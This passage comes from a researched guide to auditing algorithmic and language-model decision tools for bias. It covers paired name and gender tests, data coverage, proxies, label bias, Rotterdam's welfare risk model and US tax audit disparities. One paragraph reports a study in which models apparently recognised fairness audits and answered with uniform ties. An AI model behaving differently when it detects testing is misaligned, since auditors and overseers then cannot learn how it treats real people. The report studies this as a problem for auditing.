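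The clusters also could not show whether the ratings were justified. European law can permit a rule that disadvantages one group if the rule serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. Holstege and colleagues therefore treat their tool as a starting point for human experts, who have to make that judgement.

### Tools built on language models

A large language model learns to produce text by training on huge amounts of it, and the model's developer rarely shares the training data. Even a provider that builds a tool for caseworkers on such a model may never have seen that data. But an auditor can inspect what the provider adds: the prompt (the instructions sent with each case), any reference documents the tool consults, and any examples used for fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task.

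These additions can change how a tool treats different groups. Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou (2026), in *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction*, used versions of the Llama 3 model to predict where 471 homeless people would end up living. For each type of housing, they measured how often the model was right about the people who got it, and compared the rate for each race and gender with the overall rate.

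| Version of the larger model | Accuracy | Largest gap from the overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 23.2% | 11.2 points |
| Fine-tuned | 70.2% | 20.9 points |
| Fine-tuned, with summaries of outreach workers' notes | 68.6% | 9.7 points |
| The same, with a prompt that stressed each person's earlier housing | 68.6% | 47.0 points |

The data contained about four men for every woman, which the researchers think is why fine-tuning widened the gap. The last two rows have the same accuracy, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would have seen no reason to look at the prompt. The sizes of the gaps are uncertain because the test set held about 70 people, and a few individuals could change a small group's rate substantially.

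An auditor can also test the finished tool by sending it pairs of inputs that differ only in a protected attribute. Economists have long tested employers this way, by sending them identical résumés under different names. The test needs only query access, and any consistent difference in the answers must come from the attribute or the way the input signals it. But the test cannot detect bias that works through proxies. DUO's score would have passed, because changing a student's ethnic origin but not her address or course would not have changed her score.

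### Care records with the gender swapped

*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) applied a paired test to summaries of real case notes. Some councils in England use language models to condense such notes, and a social worker may rely on the summary when deciding how much care someone needs.

Rickman took social workers' descriptions of 617 older people from a London council, 361 of them women, and had Meta's Llama 3 produce a version of each with the gender swapped. A program then checked that both versions had the same number of sentences and the same words apart from gendered ones. Rickman left out texts that would not make sense after a swap, such as those mentioning a mastectomy. Four models summarised both versions at six length limits, giving 29,616 summaries. Llama 3 and Google's Gemma dated from 2024, and BART and T5 from 2019.

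Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences, while Gemma showed the most. Gemma used 15,065 words about physical health for men and 14,391 for women, a difference of about 5%, and about 8% more words about mental health for men. The differences in how often it used individual words were far larger. "Complex" appeared 167 times for men and 105 times for women, and 18 of the 19 uses of "disabled" were about men. One man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19 after a fall, while the woman's mentioned only "health complications".

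Rickman also checked whether the models had invented the men's illnesses. A search for 54 medical terms found only 18 cases of this across all the summaries, so Gemma was mostly leaving out facts about women.

The study used short texts from one council and did not measure whether social workers would give women less care after reading these summaries. Llama 3's clean result may be less reliable because the model had also tidied and rewritten the texts it then summarised. For hiring tools, *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) recommends using one family of models to write the test résumés and another to judge them.

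Later models can also do well on one measure and badly on another. In the summary tests of *HALF* (2025), Claude 4 had the least gender bias in word choice but the worst score for inventing demographic details. When a tool gives both a decision and an explanation, the auditor has to compare both. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that bias can appear in a medical explanation even if the answer stays the same.

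### What newer paired tests add

Results for one model may not apply to its successors. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of job applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or White Americans. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, a gap in acceptance rates of 2.1 percentage points. Every model from 2024 or later showed either no clear gap or a gap of up to 3 points in favour of Black names.

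Language models can also answer the same question differently each time, so the auditor has to measure that noise. Suppose the benefits office used a language model to mark applications as urgent or routine. The auditor sends it 1,000 pairs, and the two answers differ in 60 of them. She then sends 1,000 applications twice without changing anything, and the answers differ for 50. Most of the 60 differences could therefore be noise. But noise should affect both groups equally, so if all 60 were noise, about 30 should go against group B, and rarely more than 38. If 45 do, the tool is probably biased against group B.

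Young and Matthews (2026) show in *EQUITRIAGE* why an audit needs to check both how often a model's answers change with a patient's sex and in which direction. They created female and male versions of 9,346 emergency cases from a Boston hospital and asked five models how urgent each was. The two versions got different ratings in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs, depending on the model. Nemotron-3-Super changed its rating most often but came close to treating the sexes evenly. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the woman the less urgent rating 2.15 times as often as the man.

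Hiding the patient's name, age and gender cut the changes in Gemini-3-Flash's answers from 11.7% to 0.5%, close to its noise level of 0.4%. It also removed the imbalance in DeepSeek-V3.1's answers, but a ratio of 1.25 remained when the researchers left the age in. An office that plans to fix a tool by hiding details would need to repeat the test with those details hidden.

Models may also detect that they are being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five recent models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency care. When the models had to rank identical applications under different names, they declared a tie every time, and when asked what the request was for, they usually called it a test of fairness or bias. They also declared ties between applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties may just be a response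 to the otherwise identical text. Either way, auditors can't learn from a tie how the model ranks real applicants.

The researchers therefore hid the comparison among applications of varying quality. Across all the formats they tried, none of their 36 planned comparisons showed a group difference that remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Being listed first helped a candidate about as much as, or more than, the largest group difference they measured in the rankings. To see what the test could detect, they added artificial bias to some rankings. The test reliably detected shifts of a quarter of a position or more, but not the smaller shifts that researchers disagree about.

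*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) also found no group difference that remained significant after correction, in 1,386 comparisons across 24 configurations of 17 models. It ruled out all but small differences in the models' judgments of pain severity. The evidence was weaker for opioid prescriptions, and the first of the paper's two studies could not exclude gaps of about 20 percentage points.

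Responses varied far more between configurations than between patients. The same White male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings. The researchers advise auditors to use several names for each group, since a single name can have associations of its own, and to test every configuration that an organisation uses. At the benefits office, that would mean repeating the paired test whenever the supplier changes the model or the prompt.

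## Testing who is in the data and who is missing

Once an auditor has the records, she can check whether they describe the people the tool will score. She starts by defining the population the tool serves, because every later comparison depends on it. Then she compares the data with that population, both for single groups and for combinations of groups. She also finds where values are missing and checks which years and places the records come from. Last, she tests whether the inputs reveal which group a person belongs to.

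### The population and its groups

The benefits office's tool will score everyone who applies, so the natural population is the year's 10,000 applicants, but that leaves out people who qualify and never apply. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) argues that the unreliability of the Dutch welfare system deters people from applying for money they are owed. To detect that, an auditor would have to compare applicants with everyone eligible.

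Group B makes up 20% of the office's applicants but 33.3% of the 1,200 cases that caseworkers investigated. If they had ignored group when picking cases, the auditor would expect about 960 from A and 240 from B. The chi-square test takes the difference between each actual and expected count, squares it, divides by the expected count and adds up the results:

(800 − 960)² / 960 + (400 − 240)² / 240 = 26.7 + 106.7 ≈ 133

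With two groups, this number exceeds 3.84 by chance only 5% of the time, so a value of 133 shows that the office selected the groups at different rates. A model trained on these cases will not necessarily be unfair, because caseworkers picked cases at random within each group, and the investigated cases therefore show the correct error rate of 10% for both.

The additional cases also make group B's measured error rate more precise. With 400 cases, chance moves that rate by about 3 points either way, compared with about 3.9 points in a proportional sample of 240. Group A's margin grows slightly, from 1.9 points to 2.1.

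Chi-square also grows with the number of records. The same shares among 12 cases would give a chi-square of only 1.3, while a trivial excess among 120,000 cases, 20.5% instead of 20%, would give about 19. The auditor should therefore also report the ratio of the shares, here 33.3 / 20, or about 1.67.

Having too few cases from a group usually does more damage than having too many. From 2017 until 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a machine learning model to choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. In *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, Braun, Constantaras and colleagues describe how they obtained the model and its training data. People under 27 made up 6.93% of recipients, so a proportional share of the 12,707 training cases would have been about 880, but the data included only 52. If half of those 52 had broken the rules, as in the training data overall, the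 margin of error on that rate would be about 14 percentage points either way, compared with about 3 for 880 cases. Age was nevertheless the model's most important input, and being young raised a person's risk score.

The way cases entered Rotterdam's data was a further problem. About half of the training cases were labelled as involving some kind of illegality, compared with about 21% in a random sample of recipients. The city had combined random checks with anonymous tips and "theme" investigations of particular groups, such as all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. If tips uncovered more fraud than theme investigations, and women entered the data mostly through tips, the model would learn to associate women with fraud even if women and men broke the rules equally often. An auditor therefore needs the decision logs as well as a count of each group's cases.

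### Combinations and missing values

Data with the right share of women and the right share of people under 27 can still contain hardly any women under 27. But subgroups quickly become small when an auditor combines characteristics. Splitting the 400 investigated cases from group B by sex and four age bands gives eight subgroups of about 50 people, each with a margin of error of about 8.5 points. It is better to choose a few combinations in advance, based on complaints and advice from people who know the service.

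Results from Rotterdam's model show why it is worth testing combinations of characteristics. Braun and colleagues made copies of the training data, changed selected characteristics in every record and scored the copies. When they changed only gender, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to get a high-risk score. When they changed every record to describe a migrant mother, a high-risk score was more than five times as likely as when they changed every record to describe a single Dutch man.

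The auditor maps missing values by calculating the share of empty fields in each column, separately for each group. Deleting incomplete records can change who is in the data. Suppose income is missing from 5% of the office's investigated cases in group A and 20% of those in group B. Deleting these cases would leave 760 from A and 320 from B, and B's share would fall from 33.3% to 29.6%. Because B makes up 20% of applicants, the data would look more representative, even though the office had deleted a fifth of its investigated cases from B. The auditor should therefore compare the groups before and after every exclusion.

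Missing values can look like ordinary data. Rotterdam recorded each person's language as a number, and about half the people in the data had a 0. The city did not know what the 0 meant, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023). Braun and colleagues found that people with this code were over-represented among the high scores. They also found that caseworkers commented less often on the attitude of people with poor Dutch, and that the missing comments slightly raised the score for one profile they tested.

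### Period and place

The records may cover every group and still come from the wrong years or neighbourhoods. Rotterdam's theme investigations changed every year, so the mix of people in its data could change too. An auditor can count cases by month and district and mark the dates when rules or selection methods changed. If all of a group's cases come from a period with different rules, she can learn little from its total about how well the data cover that group today.

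Text and images collected from the web rarely come with such records. In *SoUnD Framework*, Díaz, Dev and colleagues suggest using the sources' web addresses and publication dates. Source and date can matter a great deal. For example, image classifiers trained mainly on Western pictures are less accurate on pictures from elsewhere, and data for languages with little online text may consist largely of religious or historical writing.

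Auditors using their framework check who is in the data, what content is in it, and how the two are associated. Checking the associations catches problems that counting people would miss. For example, a dataset could mention two religions equally often but mention one of them mostly in articles about violence.

### Whether the inputs reveal the group

To find proxies for group membership, the auditor trains a second model to predict each person's group from the other inputs, then tests it on records not used in training. At the benefits office, always guessing "A" would be right 80% of the time, so the second model has to beat that. Even one column can help predict the group, such as whether the office has investigated an applicant. Among investigated applicants, 33.3% belong to group B, compared with 18.2% of the rest.

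A model has little reason to use this information unless it also helps predict the label. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, therefore measure both in a method called G-AUDIT. It gives each attribute, such as a patient's sex or the year of a scan, two scores:

- *Utility* is how much knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the label. The formula is H(Y) − H(Y|A), where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label and H(Y|A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known.
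- *Detectability* is how well a model can recover the attribute from the data. The researchers divide the data into parts, train a model on all but one, predict the attribute in the part left out, and repeat until every record has a prediction. They then measure how much the predictions reveal about the true values.

An attribute that scores high on both could become a shortcut that the model uses instead of learning the task. In the office's investigated cases, group membership has zero utility because both groups have an error rate of 10%. Identifying who belongs to B would not make a model trained on those cases more accurate, however easily the model could do it. Group membership would become useful if the developers counted the 8,800 unexamined applications as free of errors, because B's recorded error rate would then be 2% and A's 1%.

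Sometimes the label shapes the data, as when a disease changes how a scan looks. A model could then guess an attribute by recognising the disease. To prevent this, the researchers train a separate detection model for each value of the label. They do not do this when the data determine the label, because doing so could create a false association. For example, if injuries and disease can both cause death, then among patients who died, those without injuries are more likely to have had a disease, even if the two are unrelated among patients in general.

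The researchers first applied G-AUDIT to 25,331 skin lesion images used to train models that tell malignant lesions from benign ones.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Patient's skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The attributes of most concern were year and image size, which do not describe the patients. They can indicate which clinic or camera an image came from, and a model could recover them even though the researchers had resized every image. A model might learn that pictures from a certain clinic usually show malignancy, then fail at a hospital where that is not true. The score of zero for skin colour means only that it did not help predict the label. A dataset with very few dark-skinned patients could get the same score, so G-AUDIT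 cannot replace a count of who is in the data.

Clinical specialty was more useful than the patient's race or sex for recognising two of the three types of stigmatising language in excerpts from medical records. But all the gynaecology patients were women, and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black, so a model that relied on specialty could still treat patients differently by race or sex.

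The third dataset contained 34,386 intensive-care records used to predict deaths. Many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an unrecorded temperature.

To estimate the damage, the researchers added an artificial marker to the data, linked it to the label during training, and reversed the link in the test. In the worst case for the skin images, the AUC fell by about 0.2. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A drop of 0.2 would make most medical tools unusable, but this estimate assumes that the model can always detect the attribute and that the link reverses completely.

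G-AUDIT ranks attributes for experts to examine but sets no threshold for a dangerous score. Ventilator use was highly detectable in the intensive-care data, but a doctor might consider it a legitimate sign of severe illness.

### Faces without recorded attributes

Image collections often have no record of people's age, gender or skin colour, so an auditor has to infer these before counting how many people are in each group. Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025), in *Fairness is in the details*, did this for 10,000 computer-generated faces and 1,500 photographs of celebrities.

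Three people labelled every image by hand so the researchers could check their method against those labels. For skin, they used the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts people into six types by how their skin reacts to the sun, and merged the two middle types because non-experts could hardly tell them apart. Neural networks then predicted the same attributes. They got gender right for at least 94% of faces, but skin type for only about 76% of the generated faces and at most 65% of the celebrities.

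The researchers ran two kinds of test. A parity test compares each group's share of the data with its share of a reference population. An equal-representation test compares men with women, for example by the share of each in their twenties. To allow for the networks' errors, the parity test replaces some predictions with random draws from the reference population, such as 10% of them if a network is right 90% of the time. It repeats this many times and takes the median result. The equal-representation test instead swaps some people between the two genders and makes other adjustments.

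These corrections make the audit more lenient. The data passed 6 of 135 parity tests without them and 20 with them. They also changed 88 of 126 equal-representation results, 84 of them in the lenient direction. Lafargue and colleagues accept that the equal-representation test may miss some real differences, because they fear that too many false alarms would put people off using it. An auditor should therefore treat a pass as weak evidence.

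The parity correction also does not fix the estimate. The benefits-office auditor guesses each applicant's group correctly 90% of the time, and she counts 26% of applicants as group B when the true share is 20%. Replacing a tenth of her guesses would lower her count only to 25.4%. If she knows her error rates, she can calculate the true share. Her count includes 10% of group A and 90% of group B, so the true share is (26 − 10) / (90 − 10), or 20%.

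Even with the corrections, the audit found large imbalances. Among the celebrities, 73% of women and 36% of men were in their twenties. In the generated set, women were 1.37 times as likely as men to have the lightest skin type, and men were 1.41 times as likely as women to have the darkest.

Results of the parity test depend heavily on the reference population. The researchers used world figures for age and skin type, which would suit a product sold worldwide but not one for a single city. World figures for skin type are also rough, with the second-darkest type, for instance, accounting for between 15% and 25% of people.

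### Caseworkers' opinions and language skills in Rotterdam

Rotterdam's model had 315 inputs, and ethnic origin was not one of them. About 20 concerned language, including how well a person spoke Dutch and whether they had met the official language requirement. Braun and colleagues set all of these to poor Dutch in one copy of the data and to good Dutch in another. People in the poor-Dutch copy were about 2.2 times as likely to get a high-risk score. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers selecting people by language to be indirect discrimination by origin, and Rotterdam eventually concluded that its language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for a migrant background.

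Another 54 inputs, or 17%, recorded caseworkers' opinions, including remarks on clothing and on how well someone coped with setbacks. The model's input for the general comment field was 1 if a caseworker had written anything and 0 if not, so praise and criticism had the same effect. The Pulitzer Center adds that the caseworkers' manual did not mention that their notes would feed a risk score.

The city removed sex and several language inputs in 2021, according to a list that van Schie and colleagues compiled from a city letter. It kept the age at which a mother had her first child, which would reveal sex if the field is empty for men. Testing whether the remaining inputs could predict sex would probably have exposed this.

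Braun and colleagues did not get the labels, so they could not compare error rates between groups.

### Data that match the population and still encode injustice

Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage* (2023) also describes a planned replacement model, trained only on recipients whom the city had picked at random for review, so that bias from its earlier selection methods would not carry over. The city later cancelled the replacement too, according to a press report in Gemeente Rotterdam's answers to councillors.

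A random sample matches the population apart from chance, but it also reproduces any unequal treatment recorded in the data. Even if the benefits office trained its tool on correct records for all 10,000 applicants, a column for past investigations would mark 20% of group B and 10% of group A, although both groups make errors equally often. The data would pass every test of coverage and still carry the office's unequal treatment into the new tool.

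Van Schie and colleagues make a broader version of this objection. They trace Rotterdam's interest in recipients' children, relationships and language to older Dutch ideas about who deserves welfare. They argue that comparing the model's inputs with that history could have exposed the bias before the city used the model. They also point out that almost none of the inputs they examined has a direct causal link to fraud, and that the list omits obvious candidates such as the amount of benefit a person receives.

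This kind of reading needs no access to the model or to personal data, so an auditor can do it early. But it cannot show how an input affects people's scores. The city's list ranks inputs by how much the model relied on them and does not show whether each one raised or lowered the score. The journalists had to run tests to find that having children raised it. The two methods work best together, because an auditor can use the history to choose which inputs to test.

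The human rights organisation Amnesty International wants governments banned from using risk-profiling algorithms (van Trigt, *Amnesty International*, 2026) and wants public bodies to stop using them now. Rotterdam justified profiling by saying that it could not interview all of its roughly 33,000 benefit recipients, and that a good model would spare people with sound claims a stressful investigation.

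The old model seems to have spared few innocent people from investigation, judging by the city's own figures. Random checks found a problem in about 21% of cases, and the city's evaluation rated the model as 50% more accurate than random selection. If that means 1.5 times as many problems per investigation, more than two-thirds of the people the model selected had still done nothing wrong. Random selection would have investigated somewhat more innocent people but spread the investigations evenly, while the model concentrated them on young people, parents and people with poor Dutch. More representative data might have improved the model's accuracy, but the city would still have had to decide whether the gain justified investigating these groups more often.

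## Testing the labels

Data that cover every group can still produce an unreliable model if the labels are bad. A label may record an official's decision, which can be wrong. It may be wrong more often for one group than for another, or exist only for cases that somebody chose to examine. The audit records of the US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), have all of these faults.

Many IRS audits concern the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to working people on low and middle incomes that depends partly on how many children they have. The IRS conducts most of these audits by post. If a taxpayer does not send back adequate proof, it refuses the credit and records the case as a "change", just as it does when it finds a mistake. Someone who never saw the letter therefore gets the same label as someone who claimed a child they weren't entitled to claim. In *The Effects of EITC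 Correspondence Audits on Low-Income Earners*, Guyton, Leibel and colleagues (2023) studied a sample covering roughly 30% of these postal audits from 2008 to 2015. Just over 75% ended in refusal because the letter came back undelivered, nobody answered, or the answer was insufficient. Some of these people may have known that they did not qualify, and others may not have understood what the IRS wanted, but the records don't show which.

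These wrong labels probably fall more often on Black taxpayers, who, according to IRS research, are less likely to answer the agency's letters. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports this finding in *Tax Enforcement* (2024). It warns that because the IRS uses past results to plan new audits, it may keep selecting the kinds of people who don't reply.

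The IRS also has no label for the returns it did not audit, a problem called selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the same problem in courts. When a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody can observe whether that person would have failed to appear or committed another crime if released.

### Why an accuracy test misses these faults

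Before release, developers usually set aside some labelled cases and check how often the model's predictions match the labels. But those labels come from the same office and procedure as the training labels, so a model that has learned to repeat the office's mistakes will score well.

Suppose the invented benefits office counted every unanswered letter as an error, and that among investigated applicants with sound claims, 5% in group A and 15% in group B did not answer. The office would then record 116 errors in A instead of 80, and 94 in B instead of 40. A tool that predicted these labels perfectly would show no false positives when tested against them, but it would wrongly flag 5% of the sound applications from A and 15% of those from B.

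*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) calls this the "biased ruler effect" and measures it in models that outline objects in pictures. The researchers deliberately damaged labels, then compared the accuracy gap between groups measured on those labels with the true gap, measured on clean ones. When they raised the level of damage from 50% to 75% on pictures of celebrities, the measured gap shrank from 11.4 to 10.0 points, while the true gap grew from 5.5 to 17.0. A developer with only the damaged labels would have thought the model was becoming fairer, and a correction that closed the measured gap could have widened the true one.

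Bad labels can do more harm than missing data about a group. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) added faults to the training data of seven common datasets and left the test data unchanged. They either removed some or all of the disadvantaged group's cases or changed some of its favourable labels to unfavourable ones. Removing cases led to less discrimination than earlier research had suggested, while wrong labels combined with proxies for group membership could be far more harmful. The test data may also contain faults, because one of the datasets is about reoffending and the police do not watch every neighbourhood equally. Still, the result is a good reason for an auditor with little time to check the labels before asking for more data on a small group.

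### Applications that nobody investigated

Many databases would store the benefits office's 8,800 uninvestigated applications as correct because nobody recorded an error in them. The error rates would then be incorrectly calculated as 1% for group A (80 / 8,000) and 2% for group B (40 / 2,000), and a model trained on these records would learn that group B makes errors at twice the rate of group A.

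An accuracy test on the same records would score a tool that never flagged anyone above a perfect tool. Only 120 applications have a recorded error, so the tool that never flagged anyone would agree with 98.8% of the labels. A perfect tool would flag all 1,000 applications that really contain errors, but 880 of those have no recorded error. The test would count those 880 flags as mistakes and put the perfect tool's accuracy at 91.2%.

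Filling in missing labels this way is common outside welfare offices. After a cardiac arrest, doctors may withdraw life support from a patient they expect not to recover, and then nobody can find out whether the patient would have recovered. According to *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025), biomedical researchers routinely assume that the doctors were right and label these patients as unable to recover. A model trained on these labels can repeat the doctors' mistakes, and its predictions can become self-fulfilling if doctors withdraw treatment because of them.

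The office can avoid the false 1% and 2% by using only the investigated applications, because caseworkers picked those at random within each group. If caseworkers had instead picked the applications they found suspicious, the investigated cases would also mislead the auditor.

Suppose caseworkers ranked applications by how suspicious they looked, then investigated the top 10% from group A and the top 20% from group B. Suppose also that their suspicions were equally good for both groups. The records might look like this:

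| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated on suspicion | 800 | 400 |
| Errors found | 240 | 80 |
| Error rate among investigated applications | 30% | 20% |
| Error rate if all others count as correct | 3% | 4% |
| True error rate | 10% | 10% |

Group A now seems worse if the auditor uses only investigated applications, and group B seems worse if she counts uninvestigated applications as correct. Both comparisons are false. B's rate among investigated applications is lower only because caseworkers investigated B's applications on weaker grounds.

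An auditor can sometimes correct for this from the records alone. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that exact estimates are possible under two assumptions. The first is that, among cases with the same recorded details, the decision to examine a case was unrelated to its true outcome. The second is that every type of case had some chance of being examined. At the benefits office, the first assumption fails if caseworkers acted on something they never wrote down, such as a hesitant answer on the telephone. The second fails if they never investigated pensioners, and no calculation can then recover the pensioners' error rate from the labels.

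Ignoring the missing outcomes of rejected people can make a bad model look better and better. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a small mathematical example where the decision-maker accepts only one type of person, and every accepted person turns out well. The model's error on the accepted cases keeps falling as its setting becomes more extreme, so training pushes the setting to the most extreme value allowed, and the data don't include the people whose outcomes would have shown this to be a mistake.

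### Drawing cases by lot

The strongest remedy is a random review sample, in which the office picks cases at random and examines each one fully, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. If the benefits office had chosen its earlier cases on suspicion, it might now draw 400 applications at random from each group. That would estimate each group's error rate to within about 3 percentage points and the difference between the groups to within about 4.

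The auditor could then work out how caseworkers had treated people whose applications contained errors:

chance of investigation given an error = (error rate among investigated applications × share of the group investigated) / true error rate

For group A this is 30% × 10% / 10%, or 30%. For group B it is 20% × 20% / 10%, or 40%. The same calculation for sound applications gives 7.8% for A and 17.8% for B, so caseworkers were more than twice as likely to investigate a sound application if it came from group B. These calculations need the true error rate, which only the random sample could provide.

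The sample is expensive. The office would investigate 800 people, about 720 of whom had done nothing wrong. It would find about 80 errors, compared with about 213 if it investigated 800 people on suspicion. It can spread the cost by drawing some cases every month, but it would then wait longer for a precise answer.

The examination also has to be thorough. If the office picks cases at random but still counts unanswered letters as errors, its labels will still be unreliable. In the IRS's random audits, an auditor often speaks to the taxpayer by telephone or in person, and Guyton and colleagues think this is one reason why fewer people fail to respond. Examiners still miss some errors, so the IRS adjusts its random-audit results to account for them. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) reports that this adjustment nearly doubles the figure for individuals.

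### Rereading, comparing and setting limits

When new investigations are impossible, two reviewers can independently reread a sample of old files. The auditor first removes each applicant's name and group, the original finding and any score from the tool, so that these don't sway the reviewers. She then checks how closely the reviewers agree with each other and with the original labels.

Raw agreement overstates the reviewers' consistency when errors are rare, because they would often agree by chance. Suppose they read 200 files. Both find an error in 16 and no error in 168, and each finds an error in 8 files that the other passes. They agree on 92% of files. But each marked 12% of the files, and if they had done so at random, they would still have agreed about 79% of the time (0.12² + 0.88²). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for chance. Here it is (0.92 − 0.79) /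 (1 − 0.79), or about 0.62, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The auditor should calculate kappa for each group. If it is much lower for group B, the rules for deciding what counts as an error may be less clear for B's applications.

Two reviewers who each spend an hour on every file would need 400 hours in total for this sample, which is usually much cheaper than 200 new investigations. However, they may agree because they share a prejudice, and a postcode left in the file can still reveal an applicant's group. Reviewers also cannot recover facts nobody collected. If a file contains only an unanswered letter, they can tell that the label has no basis but not whether the claim was sound.

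Auditors can use expert estimates of outcomes that nobody observed, as long as they treat them as estimates. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), experts judged whether patients without an observed outcome would have recovered. The researchers used standard accuracy measures for patients whose outcome was certain and compared the model's predictions with the experts' imperfect guesses for the rest. Keeping the two results separate lets readers see how much of a model's apparent accuracy depends on guesses.

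A weaker check is to compare several outcome measures. The IRS judges its selection system mainly by the share of audits that change nothing, and a low share looks like success. GAO recommended that the agency calculate this share in three ways: for all audits, excluding all audits closed for missing or insufficient replies, and excluding only those closed because the taxpayer never replied. If a group's error rate falls sharply when audits with no reply are excluded, the label depends heavily on who replies. GAO also suggested measuring the revenue that audits protect, because a count of errors gives small and large mistakes equal weight.

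This takes little work if the organisation already records why it closed each case. Otherwise, the organisation has to change its case-management software. It adds no information about cases that nobody examined. The measures may also disagree, and somebody then has to decide which matters most.

If none of these checks is possible, the auditor can still calculate the lowest and highest possible values of the true error rate. In the example where caseworkers chose which applications to examine based on suspicion, group A's 7,200 unexamined applications could all be sound or all contain errors, so A's true error rate is between 3% and 93%. For group B, the range is 4% to 84%. These ranges require no assumptions about the unexamined applications, but they are so wide that they are almost useless.

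She can narrow the ranges by assuming that unexamined applications contain errors no more often than investigated ones, which is reasonable if caseworkers' suspicions were better than chance. They become 3% to 30% for A and 4% to 20% for B. Both still contain the true rate of 10%, but they overlap so much that she cannot say which group makes more errors. Computing bounds takes only an analyst's time, but nobody can check the assumption from the same records, so the auditor should print it next to the result.

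### Racial disparities in US tax audits

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) combined random audits, several outcome measures and bounds. The researchers had data on about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and about 780,000 ordinary audits of those returns. Because the IRS does not choose ordinary audits at random, the researchers could not use them to determine how much tax the whole population had underreported. For that, they used 71,878 returns from 2010 to 2014 that the IRS had selected at random within categories of taxpayer and examined almost line by line.

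The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from the person's first name, surname and neighbourhood. They then used two methods to estimate the gap in audit rates between Black and other taxpayers. The first weights each return by that probability, and understates the gap if Black taxpayers face more audits than other people with the same estimated probability. The second fits a straight line relating audit rates to the probability, and overstates the gap if, among people of the same race, those with a higher estimated probability face more audits. The researchers matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records that state race, and found that both conditions held. The true gap should therefore lie between the two estimates.

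They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The difference was between 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points, in a year when the IRS audited about 0.5% of all returns. Among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, which the IRS audits heavily, the ratio was still 2.9 to 4.4, so Black taxpayers being more likely to claim the credit does not fully explain the gap.

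The IRS selects most of these claimants automatically and does not use race as an input. It might have audited Black claimants more often because they left more tax unreported. The researchers tested this with the same kind of calculation as in the benefits-office example, taking the true rates from the random audits. At every level of unreported tax, the IRS was more likely to audit Black claimants than other claimants.

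They then treated the randomly audited claimants as a small population and simulated different ways of choosing 1.45% of them, the actual audit rate for claimants. They knew each of these claimants' audit results, so they could compare a perfect selection with one based on a model's predictions. The table uses the weighting method, which gives the lower estimate of the actual gap.

| How the IRS chooses claimants | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
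|---|---|---|
| Its actual selection in 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Most unreported tax of any kind, perfectly known | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Most unreported tax of any kind, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest overclaim of credits, perfectly known | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest overclaim of credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% |

Changing the target from overclaimed credits to all unreported tax reversed the gap. The largest unreported sums come from people who hide so much business income that they appear to qualify for the credit, and these people are disproportionately not Black. Overclaimed credits more often involve a child the taxpayer was not entitled to claim. In the random audits, about 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of others' had this error. The researchers suggest that lower marriage rates contribute, because someone who helps support an unmarried partner's child generally cannot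 claim that child.

The target explains only part of the gap. With perfect knowledge of overclaimed credits, the difference between the groups would be about 1.1 percentage points, but the model's predictions widened it to about 1.75, close to the actual 1.96. The model's errors therefore fell disproportionately on Black claimants. One likely cause is that birth records more often lack the father's details for children claimed by Black taxpayers, which makes valid claims harder to confirm.

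The IRS keeps its selection method confidential, so the researchers had to infer how much the method's target mattered. Their inference is well supported, because government documents describe the main selection programme as a search for ineligible credit claims, and a model built to find such claims produced nearly the same gap as the real system.

A new target would make audits more expensive. A claimant's return with substantial business income costs about $370 to audit, compared with $23 for other claimants' returns. In the simulation, such returns rose from 3% to 93% of those selected, and total audit costs rose almost tenfold. The audits still detected far more in extra unreported tax than they added in cost. With a fixed budget, though, the IRS would have to audit fewer people.

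### What the IRS changed

Werfel (2023), then the IRS commissioner, wrote in a September letter to Congress that the agency's own work had confirmed the general findings. He announced fewer audits of the credit by mail, a change to how the risk score uses information about where children live, and pilots of two other selection methods.

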